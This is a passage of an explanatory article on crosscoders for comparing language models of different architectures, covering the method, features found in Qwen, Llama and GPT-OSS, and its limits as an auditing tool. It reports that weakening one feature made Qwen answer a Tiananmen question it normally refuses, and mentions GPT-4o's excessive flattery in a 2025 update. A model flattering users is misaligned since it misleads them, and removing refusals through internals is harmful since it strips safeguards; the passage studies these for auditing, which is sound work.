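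Other methods compare the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing text. The activations of two separately designed models don't correspond, so they can't be subtracted from each other. A crosscoder solves this by learning one list of features for both models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply them to models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

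An ordinary crosscoder tends to treat features as shared, because a shared feature helps it to reproduce both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the list into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features:

A's activations ≈ sum of (A-only and shared features)
B's activations ≈ sum of (B-only and shared features)

Each feature has its own strength for a given piece of text, and a shared feature has a separate pattern of activations in each model. Training adjusts the features to bring the sums as close as possible to the real activations.

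The researchers checked what a feature does by strengthening or weakening it while the model was writing. A feature found only in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B controlled how closely the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When they weakened it, the model answered a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. A feature found only in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B controlled claims of American superiority. In another comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that made the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. They hadn't known about that difference beforehand, so the method can find differences that nobody thought to test for.

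However, most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In experiments with artificial data, where the real differences were known, the divided crosscoder found more of them than an ordinary one but usually also produced more false positives. Its results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but some narrower features appeared in only two or three, so a single run can miss a real difference. A feature found in only one model also doesn't prove that the other lacks the concept, since the other may represent it differently.

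Nobody has yet shown that crosscoders find more than the simple method of reading answers. Kempf and colleagues compared that method with a sparse autoencoder applied to the answers, not with a crosscoder applied to the models themselves. Crosscoders could in principle find a hidden assumption such as the one about the user's gender, but they need access to the models' internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

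Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that the method might have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. That is untested, and the researchers hadn't yet applied the method to frontier models. Many updates are made by fine-tuning, and in their preliminary experiments the method also had trouble comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself.
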